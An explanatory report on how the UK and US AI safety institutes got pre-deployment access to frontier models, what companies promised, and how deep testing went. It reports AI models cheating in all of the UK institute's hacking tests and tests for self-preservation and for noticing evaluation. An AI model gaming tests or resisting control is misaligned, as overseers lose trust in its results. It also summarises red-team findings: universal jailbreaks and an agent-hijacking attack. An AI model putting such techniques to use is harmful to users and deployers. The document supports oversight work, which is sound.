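# Pre-deployment access to frontier AI models for the UK and US AI safety institutes

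## What did the companies promise in 2023 and 2024, and to whom?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time; in 2023 the usual example was OpenAI's GPT-4. Pre-deployment access means outside testers can use such a model before the company releases it to the public or to customers. Since 2023 a British and an American government body have sought that access. Their testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and for signs that a model could escape its developers' control. AI companies run similar tests themselves, but they also have a commercial reason to release the model whatever the tests show. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who started the British effort, was still arguing in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "companies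 can't be left to mark their own homework."

The UK institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of public money. On 2 November 2023 the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and stressed that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The abbreviation UK AISI fits both names. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in a speech in London on 1 November 2023, and it became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency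 officials to move to White House* (2026).

Neither institute has the legal power to make a company hand over a model, so what they could test has depended on what companies agreed to. The 2023 and 2024 agreements vary a good deal in who made them, who was meant to benefit, and how definite they were.

### "Early or priority access", June 2023

In May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test their latest models before release. He made the deal public on 12 June in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023). He said the three companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

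That sentence is the best public record of the pledge, but it is vague. "Early" suggests access before release. "Priority" could mean only that the government would get access first on launch day, and the "or" lets a company choose between the two. Sunak did not specify which models he meant, how long testing would last or how access would work. Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* noted that it was unclear what the companies would share, and officials did not know either. According to TIME, the government had negotiated the wording with the companies but none of the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street then had to work out what the phrase meant. The government first asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and these companies' most valuable asset. The companies refused, and the government dropped the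 request.

Some access followed. On 26 October, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak claimed that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". The three named companies had made a real promise to one government, but it had no legal force and contained very little that anyone could check.

### The White House commitments, July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, which published them in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first was "internal and external red-teaming", which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. The companies agreed to give particular attention to whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, find and exploit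 software flaws, control physical equipment, copy itself, or show bias. They also promised to publish a report on every significant new model the commitments covered, and agreed to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other.

The commitments did not give any government body access to a model. Each company was to develop its own red-teaming regime using "independent domain experts", and the US institute did not yet exist. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that day that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien found that the companies had not made clear whether outside experts would get the version about to go on sale or an earlier one that further training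 might still change. They also thought it unclear how much force voluntary commitments would have without legislation.

The commitments also covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not apply if a company released a model slightly weaker than its rivals' best. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same matters came into force.

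On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that placed binding requirements on AI companies. According to *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023), companies had to notify the federal government when they trained potentially dangerous models and share the results of safety tests before making those models public. As Perrigo describes it, a company could comply by reporting this information, without giving government testers access to the model.

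### The Bletchley session, 2 November 2023

Three days later Sunak closed the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park near London. That afternoon ten national governments and the European Union held a session on safety testing with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The session produced *Safety Testing* (2023), an unsigned chair's statement in which the UK government, as host, summarised what the participants had agreed on.

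The statement from this session does not commit any company to hand over a model to the UK institute or anyone else, although many later claims about what the companies promised are based on it. The participants, including the companies, "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models and acknowledged that the risks of new models should be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed". Developers have a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing" of their own. Only the governments set out plans, which were to invest in public testing capacity, share results with one another where that is safe, and work towards common methods. The participants, again including the companies, also "expressed the shared ambition" of putting the outcomes into practice together.

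The statement also limits the role of governments. They recognised an increasing role in seeing that external evaluations take place for models "developed within their countries", under their own laws and with help from other governments "as appropriate". Most of the companies present were American. For a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, that role therefore belonged to the US government, with the UK as a partner. The statement preserves governments' responsibilities wherever a model is deployed, so it does not exclude the UK, but it does not entitle the UK to access the model either.

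Sunak described the same session in much stronger terms. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would jointly test new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" the UK already had to their models. The word "deepen" does not fit most of the companies he was addressing, because the June pledge had come from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and there is no public sign that Meta, Amazon or Mistral had given the UK any privileged access.

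Reporters mostly accepted what the prime minister said. Infosecurity Magazine ran the news under a heading saying eight firms had agreed to pre-deployment testing of their models. Perrigo, reporting from the summit, was more careful. He called the announcement "light on details" and noted that Sunak had not explained whether or how it differed from the June pledge, or whether governments would receive the models' weights or only be able to query the models.

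The company leaders' own statements that day were friendly and vague. In the UK government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely", Altman to "working with the Institute", and Nick Clegg of Meta to helping with benchmarks. None of the company statements in it mentions giving the institute a model.

On 2 November the government had given the institute the job of testing new models before release. A week later, ministers added that companies had committed to allowing it. In a written statement of 9 November, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they reported that the companies had agreed to "support the next iteration of their models to undergo appropriate independent evaluation". They also said the UK had welcomed commitments from companies at the summit "to work with the Institute to allow for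 pre-deployment testing". This is the clearest official claim that a commitment existed, but it is the government's account of what the companies had said. Ministers did not specify which companies had made the commitments or publish any of the companies' wording.

### Was there a commitment to break?

In 2024, Politico reported that several of the companies had not let the UK institute test new models before release. Critics accused them of breaking a promise, and people who follow AI policy closely then searched for a record of the promise.

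Some people infer that there was a verbal agreement. Sunak announced an agreement while the companies' leaders were at the summit, the government's press office repeated the claim, and the companies supplied warm quotations without disputing it. Several people in AI policy, some at the UK institute, had also said privately that such commitments existed. On this view, the companies probably agreed informally, and those that then released models untested broke the spirit of the agreement but did not violate any published term.

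Others think the chair's statement contains no commitment specific enough to break. They add that Sunak had a motive to overstate what he had achieved. They also worry that if critics punish companies for promises they never made, the companies will have less reason to keep the promises they do make.

A third group accepts that reading and still faults the companies. It argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind must have known that many people, including officials, believed they had promised to submit their models. On this view, a company that leaves such a belief uncorrected while it is useful, then later relies on the exact wording, has misled people even if it has not broken its word. The practical replies are that the companies may still have been negotiating with the institutes over what the commitments should be, and that a public correction would have meant contradicting a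 prime minister about his own summit.

The evidence of a promise differs by company. For Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the best evidence is the June pledge, whose wording they had negotiated, rather than anything from Bletchley. In it they promised the UK "early or priority" access, which falls short of a promise to submit every model before release. For Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Inflection, Mistral and xAI, the published record consists of a chair's statement that contains no undertaking and the British government's later descriptions. These companies may have made a verbal promise, which is perhaps even likely given what ministers told Parliament, but nobody has published its terms. No published text obliged any company to give the UK institute a particular model by a particular date.

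### Seoul and the American agreements, 2024

The next summit produced a longer document but no firmer promise of access. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies had agreed to the commitments, including Google, Meta, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, and more had joined by February 2025. These commitments are also voluntary. Each company mainly agreed to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would find intolerable. The UK government announced that a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

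Government testers have a small part in these commitments. The companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and to consider, "as appropriate", the results of outside evaluations, including any by their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) starts from a related clause, under which companies should give "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body" details that are too sensitive to publish, again "as appropriate". The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves no government can comply by saying so.

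In the Seoul text, a company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. None of the original sixteen signatories has its headquarters in Britain (Google DeepMind is in London, but the signatory was Google), so the UK was not the home government of any of them, even though it had co-hosted the summit and built the largest government testing team. It did have an indirect route to access, because the UK and US institutes had agreed in the spring of 2024 to test models jointly and to "share model access", according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. But that agreement was between governments, so it could only pass on access that one of them already had.

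On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first published promises to state who would get access, to what and when. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum sets up a framework for the institute to examine the company's "major new models" before and after public release. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements to the companies. The announcement does not define "major", and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. Even so, an official could compare a company's release schedule with this wording to see whether the company had kept its promise, which was hardly possible with "early or priority access".

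The US institute's access is based on these memoranda, not on the Bletchley summit. NIST presented them as building on Biden's executive order and the voluntary commitments of July 2023, and did not mention the summit. The memoranda covered two companies, and the US centre made further agreements in 2026.

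## Did the companies give the access, and how do outsiders check?

In April 2024, ten months after Sunak announced the first pledge, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let UK AISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models, and four people close to the matter said neither company had given the institute access to them. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without the institute testing them. Google DeepMind had given the institute access before release, according to AI Safety Newsletter's summary of Politico's report.

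Two of the companies explained their positions. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. That relationship fits the Bletchley statement's emphasis on home governments. But the US institute's first agreements, announced four months later, were with OpenAI and Anthropic, not Meta. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement" and said Anthropic was working with UK AISI on how governments might do it.

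A month later, UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published just before the Seoul summit, gave a more positive account. The institute's chair wrote that it had tested a frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies". He did not name the model or the company, but he mentioned that the Chancellor had announced the test in that year's Budget, so it took place early in 2024. The chair and Politico were both right if the model was one of Google's.

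Zach Stein-Perlman, who had recently started the website AI Lab Watch, disputed the report more directly. He wrote that people at UK AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic (he did not specify which) had told him privately that it was "very wrong". They said Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release, but that they could not say more because information about unreleased models is secret. These people were well placed to know, but they had an interest in defending the arrangement, and readers cannot check their claims. Later reporting supports Politico at least on OpenAI and Meta. In June 2024, *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the institute was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind so far. That leaves open whether Anthropic had shared any models before that month.

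### Tests with names and dates

The evidence is much better from June 2024, because companies began to name the institute in their own documents. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet that month, it disclosed that UK AISI had tested the model before release, which Hersey called "a rare move". According to the model card, the company's published description of the model and its tests, the institute examined a "near-final model" and shared its results with US AISI. Stein-Perlman's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes that passage.

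The two institutes then tested two models jointly. The first was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The institutes published their findings on 19 November in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The second was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed on 18 December. Both times the institutes gave their findings to the company before the public release. They tested what each model could do in biology, hacking and software development, and they also tried to get past Claude's safeguards. They found that o1 mostly performed about as well as earlier models, but it solved three cryptography challenges that none of them had.

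These two tests are the best-documented cases of pre-deployment access from this period. The testers published the dates and findings, and both companies independently confirmed the tests in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024). The tests also show that two of the three companies Politico had criticised in April were giving access by the end of the year, after signing memoranda with the US institute.

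The record for 2025 is thinner. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers before deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. These filters are meant to catch jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. This is one company's account of tests of its own safeguards, and it doesn't show how far the institutes also measured what the models could do.

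The British government has also published totals, but outsiders cannot work out from them how many models the institute tested before release. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that officials counted 16 models tested in the institute's first year, one of them from OpenAI. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister put the total at over 30 by October 2025 and explained that the institute tests models both before and after deployment. It can test a released model without asking for special access, and it did so with several in April 2024.

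UK AISI names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three companies that made the June 2023 pledge, as "among" the partners that have worked with it to test their most advanced models, so the list is not exhaustive.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind looked like the most cooperative company in 2024, but in 2025 it became the subject of the most public dispute over access so far.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Two weeks later Fortune (2025) asked whether either government institute had tested the model. Google's spokesperson did not answer that question, although the company had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models. Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document that gave details of specific tests and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

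Google said the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model left that stage. But TIME pointed out that Google had by then opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

In July, the government faced a question in Parliament about whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

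On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Google from 60 British MPs and peers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The letter cited the Seoul promises to report publicly on models' capabilities and risks and to disclose any part governments play in testing. The signatories called Google's delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They wanted Google to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name the government bodies that test each model, with dates. They also wanted it to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model.

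Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", the spokesperson said, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". But Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after releasing the model on 25 March.

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* presents the release as a violation of the Seoul commitments. The case on timing is weaker than it sounds, because the Seoul text did not promise early access, and some of Google's defenders note that the promise to report publicly has no deadline. The case on disclosure is stronger. Google did not say whether governments had tested the model when reporters asked in April, and it gave a clear answer only in August, under pressure from 60 parliamentarians. The older pledge to give the UK "early or priority access" bears most directly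 on the timing, but the lawmakers based their complaint on the Seoul commitments.

The argument over the word "experimental" also matters for access. If deployment means the launch of a finished product, a company can release a model to the whole public, give it to the institute a few weeks later, and still call the test pre-deployment. Google did not claim this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the commitments would not have ruled it out.

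PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, said the group had singled out Google because DeepMind is based in London, and that it was concerned about other companies too. TIME noted that xAI had still not published a safety report on Grok 4, which it released in July. OpenAI did not publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", according to Nolan. A company that does not publish a safety report may still have given the institutes access, but outsiders usually cannot find out, because these reports are one of the few places where the public learns that a government tested a model.

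### AI Lab Watch

Several outside groups and individuals have tried to track all this systematically. One of the most detailed trackers was AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman launched in spring 2024 and ran alone, without funding or affiliation. He listed what AI companies should do to reduce extreme risks, looked for public evidence that they were doing it, and scored each company. The subjects included how companies assess a model's dangers before release, secure it against theft, and govern themselves.

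He listed the companies' commitments on a separate page, and they did not affect the scores. This made sense because he wanted to see many practices that no company had promised. A company could gain points for something it had never committed to. Readers who wanted to know whether a company had kept its promises had to compare the commitments page with the record themselves.

He also questioned the companies, asking at least three of them whether they had committed to sharing models with UK AISI before deployment. He told them he suspected Sunak or Politico had imagined the commitment. He could not reach Microsoft, and the one employee who replied did so in a personal capacity and answered none of the questions. He had given the companies only a week and did not blame them for failing to reply. After he published, an Anthropic employee sent corrections, including two facts that had not been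 public, and he raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48.

*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (Stein-Perlman, May 2024) found only one recent, publicly known case of a company giving an evaluator a model before deployment. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups that apparently included UK AISI, but Stein-Perlman called the access minimal. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had examined GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, but it seemed to have had no special access since.

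That count depends on a strict definition of an evaluator. Stein-Perlman counted only expert teams running standardised tests that they had spent something like 10,000 hours developing. He excluded red-teaming in which a company invites a few specialists, such as biologists, to spend perhaps ten hours each trying to get dangerous answers out of a model. Most of the large companies had done some red-teaming with outsiders, so they would have looked much better under a looser definition. The distinction is reasonable, because specialists can easily miss in ten hours what a determined user would find later.

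The count's accuracy also depended on the public record. Stein-Perlman at first overlooked the outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro and added it after a reader pointed out the mistake. The following month, Anthropic announced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, which made a second case.

In 2025 Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he admitted that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. *I made a new safety scorecard* describes a companion site he started on the companies' own tests for dangerous capabilities. He stopped updating AI Lab Watch in September 2025.

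### The Safety Index and the White House study

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives companies letter grades. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the institute graded eight companies in December 2025 and that few of the grades were above a C. The institute surveys the companies, which can reveal unpublished facts. But a company can decline to answer, or answer in its own favour, and outsiders have little means of checking.

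*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies only on material that the companies themselves had released by 31 December 2024, so it excludes leaks and press reports. It divides the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the text of the commitments, and applies them to the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. Two of the authors separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

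The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. A zero on an indicator means the researchers found no company document good enough to earn the point. The company may have done nothing, or it may have kept its promise without publishing the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. The companies may also lack the authority to disclose what they share with governments.

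None of the 30 indicators covers whether a company let a government body test a model before release, because the White House commitments did not include that. The closest indicator is "information sharing with government". Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for it, because of their memoranda with US AISI. Meta scored zero on that indicator but 67% overall.

Google also scored zero, because Wang and colleagues found no lasting arrangement under which it gave governments non-public information. Yet Google had apparently been sharing Gemini models with the British institute since early 2024, before either OpenAI or Anthropic signed anything with the American one. The zero is correct under the study's rules, but it does not mean that Google refused to work with governments.

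### What outsiders cannot see

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what would count as keeping them, and that companies report regularly on what they have done. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments with its actions. But better reporting by companies would solve only part of the problem for government testing, because the government also keeps its side confidential.

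In January 2026 the British government answered a question in Parliament about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let UK AISI test their latest models before release. The questioner assumed that Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, replied, "The Government does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He cited commercial and security sensitivities, and added that the institute aims to publish results where it can. He neither confirmed nor denied that UK AISI had tested Gemini 3 before release.

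Ministers have been more willing to make general claims. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the government told Parliament later in 2026 that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies prior to the deployment of models". "Engaged" could mean weeks of testing or a meeting.

An outsider therefore learns of a test only if the company or the institute discloses it, often after the model is out. Before Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the public could not know that UK AISI was already testing it. Google's silence about Gemini 2.5 Pro looked much the same from outside, but the institute had not received that model before release. Silence is probably stronger evidence that a company withheld access if it has announced such tests before, as in Google's case. If a company has never discussed the subject, its silence is only weak evidence that it refused.

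## How deep was the access, and who controlled what was published?

A company can truthfully say that an institute tested its model before release whether the testers had a few days with an early version that refused many of their requests or two months with the finished model and its safeguards switched off. What testers can find depends on which checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) they receive, whether its safeguards are on, and whether they may train it further or look at its internal workings. It also depends on which company documents they may read, how long they have, and how many queries they may send.

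*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, model information and evaluation time frame. With black-box model access, testers can only send inputs and read the outputs, which sometimes include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Grey-box access gives testers some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets them fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. With white-box access, they can read and alter the model's internal calculations. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Testers with black-box access would probably miss it in a thousand tries, but testers who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is.

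Model information covers the training data, how the company will deploy the model, the company's own test results and its safeguards. Sometimes a company only makes an assertion about its results, as when OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. With fuller disclosure, evaluators could read the internal reports and transcripts and look for mistakes themselves.

Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels:

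- **Access Level 1** is black-box access with minimal information. It still includes a helpful-only model (one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests), several checkpoints, the chain of thought and the ability to switch filters off. It might suit a minor update.
- **Access Level 2** adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, the safety filters' responses and a detailed description of the company's own test methods. It might suit a model with a large jump in ability.
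- **Access Level 3** adds white-box access and the company's full internal reports. It might suit a model whose release depends on the results. No outside evaluator had yet tried white-box testing on a closed frontier model.

The minimum is 20 working days for Levels 1 and 2, a figure taken from the EU's code of practice, and longer for Level 3. Evaluators often get much less time, which means many tests don't meet even Level 1.

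### Testing what a model can do, and testing what stops it

Safeguards can greatly lower a model's test score. If a hypothetical model can solve 60% of a set of hazardous tasks but refuses 70% of requests at random, testers who have only the public version would report a score of 18% (0.6 × 0.3). A thief who stole the weights could train the refusals away and solve the full 60%. Even an ordinary user could beat 18% by asking again. If each refusal is independent, someone who asks up to five times gets past the refusals on about 83% of the tasks and solves about 50%. Real refusals are not random, so testers can't recover the true figure by simple arithmetic.

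A capability test and a safeguards test therefore need different versions of the model. Testers measuring the most a model can do need a helpful-only version and time for elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best. They need the version the public will get, with all its protections on, to measure how hard the product is to misuse. In the example, 60% would be the correct measure of capability but would give no information about how hard the product is to misuse.

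Elicitation takes time and is never complete. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes three tiers of testing. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Standard tests, which add some manual work by experts, take one to two weeks. The most thorough tests can take several weeks and can include trials of whether people do dangerous tasks better with the model's help. The institute acknowledged it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find the most a determined user could achieve.

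### The 2024 tests

The earliest known access was shallow. When Google DeepMind shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, it let outside testers turn the safety filters down or off, as Stein-Perlman noted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. These filters check a model's inputs and outputs. Switching them off does not remove refusals trained into the model, so testers could still have underestimated its capabilities.

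For the joint tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 later that year, staff at the two institutes first ran trials on practice tasks, looked for faults that might have held the model back, and adjusted their prompts and tools before running the full set. For many tasks they set the model up as an agent. Their software gave it a goal and some tools, ran each command it proposed on an isolated virtual computer, and returned the result. In the US institute's hacking test, o1 had ten attempts at each of 40 challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt. A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency reviewed the transcripts.

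These are the main scores from NIST's summaries of the Claude and o1 tests, each beside the best score among the older models the institutes used for comparison.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
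| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of these gaps mean very little. The difference between 32.5% and 35% on 40 challenges is one challenge, 13 solved rather than 14. The o1 figure for apprentice tasks is also uncertain, because the institutes' technical report gives 46%, level with the best older model, while NIST's summary gives 36%.

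In that technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also explained that the early version of o1 they tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They worked around these problems, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. The 50% score for software engineering may therefore partly reflect an unfinished model.

In biology, the US institute found that Claude performed well below human experts on most of a set of research questions. When given software tools, Claude beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models.

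The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude. The US institute used published jailbreaks, the UK institute added some of its own, and both found that they could routinely get past the protections. The version of o1 they received did not have all the protections planned for release, so testing its safeguards would have revealed little about the released product.

In the Claude report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) cautioned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested for "a limited period", without saying how long, and had spent far less than it would cost to have a human do the same tasks. Users with more time and money would probably get more out of the model.

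### Deeper access in 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a much closer arrangement. From May 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and in GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine the others separately. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI had released both products, the agent in July and GPT-5 the following month.

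UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. By OpenAI's account, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account. OpenAI had disabled these bans for the testers, so they could find faults that a real attacker would have had much more trouble reaching.

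CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it learn how the system was built, but it attacked the version already on release. It found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. The outside testing succeeded, but it was not pre-deployment testing because the public was already using the product.

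Anthropic gave the institutes similar access to its own safeguards. It supplied versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on known weaknesses, and direct access to its filters' scores. One jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the one fault.

Both accounts come from companies with an interest in looking cooperative, but UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025) confirms that both gave the institute in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards. Charnock and colleagues cite this work as an example of Level 2 access. However, the work was mostly on safeguards, and a company has much more commercial reason to welcome free help with those than a finding that its model is too dangerous to release.

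### What companies offer outside testers in general

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared how companies handle external testing, using published documents and companies' survey answers. Most of its findings describe the best terms any outside evaluator received, which may not be the terms a government institute got. Only the terms for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are specific to UK AISI, and the length of that access comes from Charnock and colleagues.

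| Model | Version tested | Safeguards | Longest access before release | Who had these terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early snapshot | Not stated | 7 days or less | UK AISI |
| GPT-5 | Early checkpoints and final candidates | Filters on, filters off, and helpful-only | 15 to 21 days | At least one outside evaluator |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | "Preview 05-06" | Filters off | 22 to 35 days | At least one unnamed evaluator |
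| Grok 4 | Same version as released | Helpful-only or base model | More than 35 days | At least one unnamed evaluator |

UK AISI estimates that a week is enough for light automated tests and perhaps the quicker standard ones. It tested Sonnet 4.5 for signs of misalignment, such as whether the model tries to preserve itself or notices that it is being tested, but a week was too short to also study the model's abilities thoroughly.

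xAI has the best terms in the table, but they are also the hardest to check, because the company reported them in the survey and named no evaluator. Charnock and colleagues, working from public documents, found no company that appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 working days.

The name of the Gemini version suggests that it dates from 6 May, six weeks after Google first made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public. If so, "pre-deployment" here means before the release of a later version of a model that people were already using.

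Google and xAI let testers send more queries than ordinary customers could, but still capped the number, which can lower a score. In July 2026 UK AISI reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that raising the usual limits on computing power changed what its tests measured. That month it also reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, which is a good reason for testers to want the chain of thought as well as the final score.

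### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the results. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

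Anthropic then gave UK AISI a newer checkpoint, which the institute found stronger. The checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but the success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The institute published these results in May. Because both checkpoints had the same model name, a reader relying on the first results, published about a month earlier, would have underestimated the newer one.

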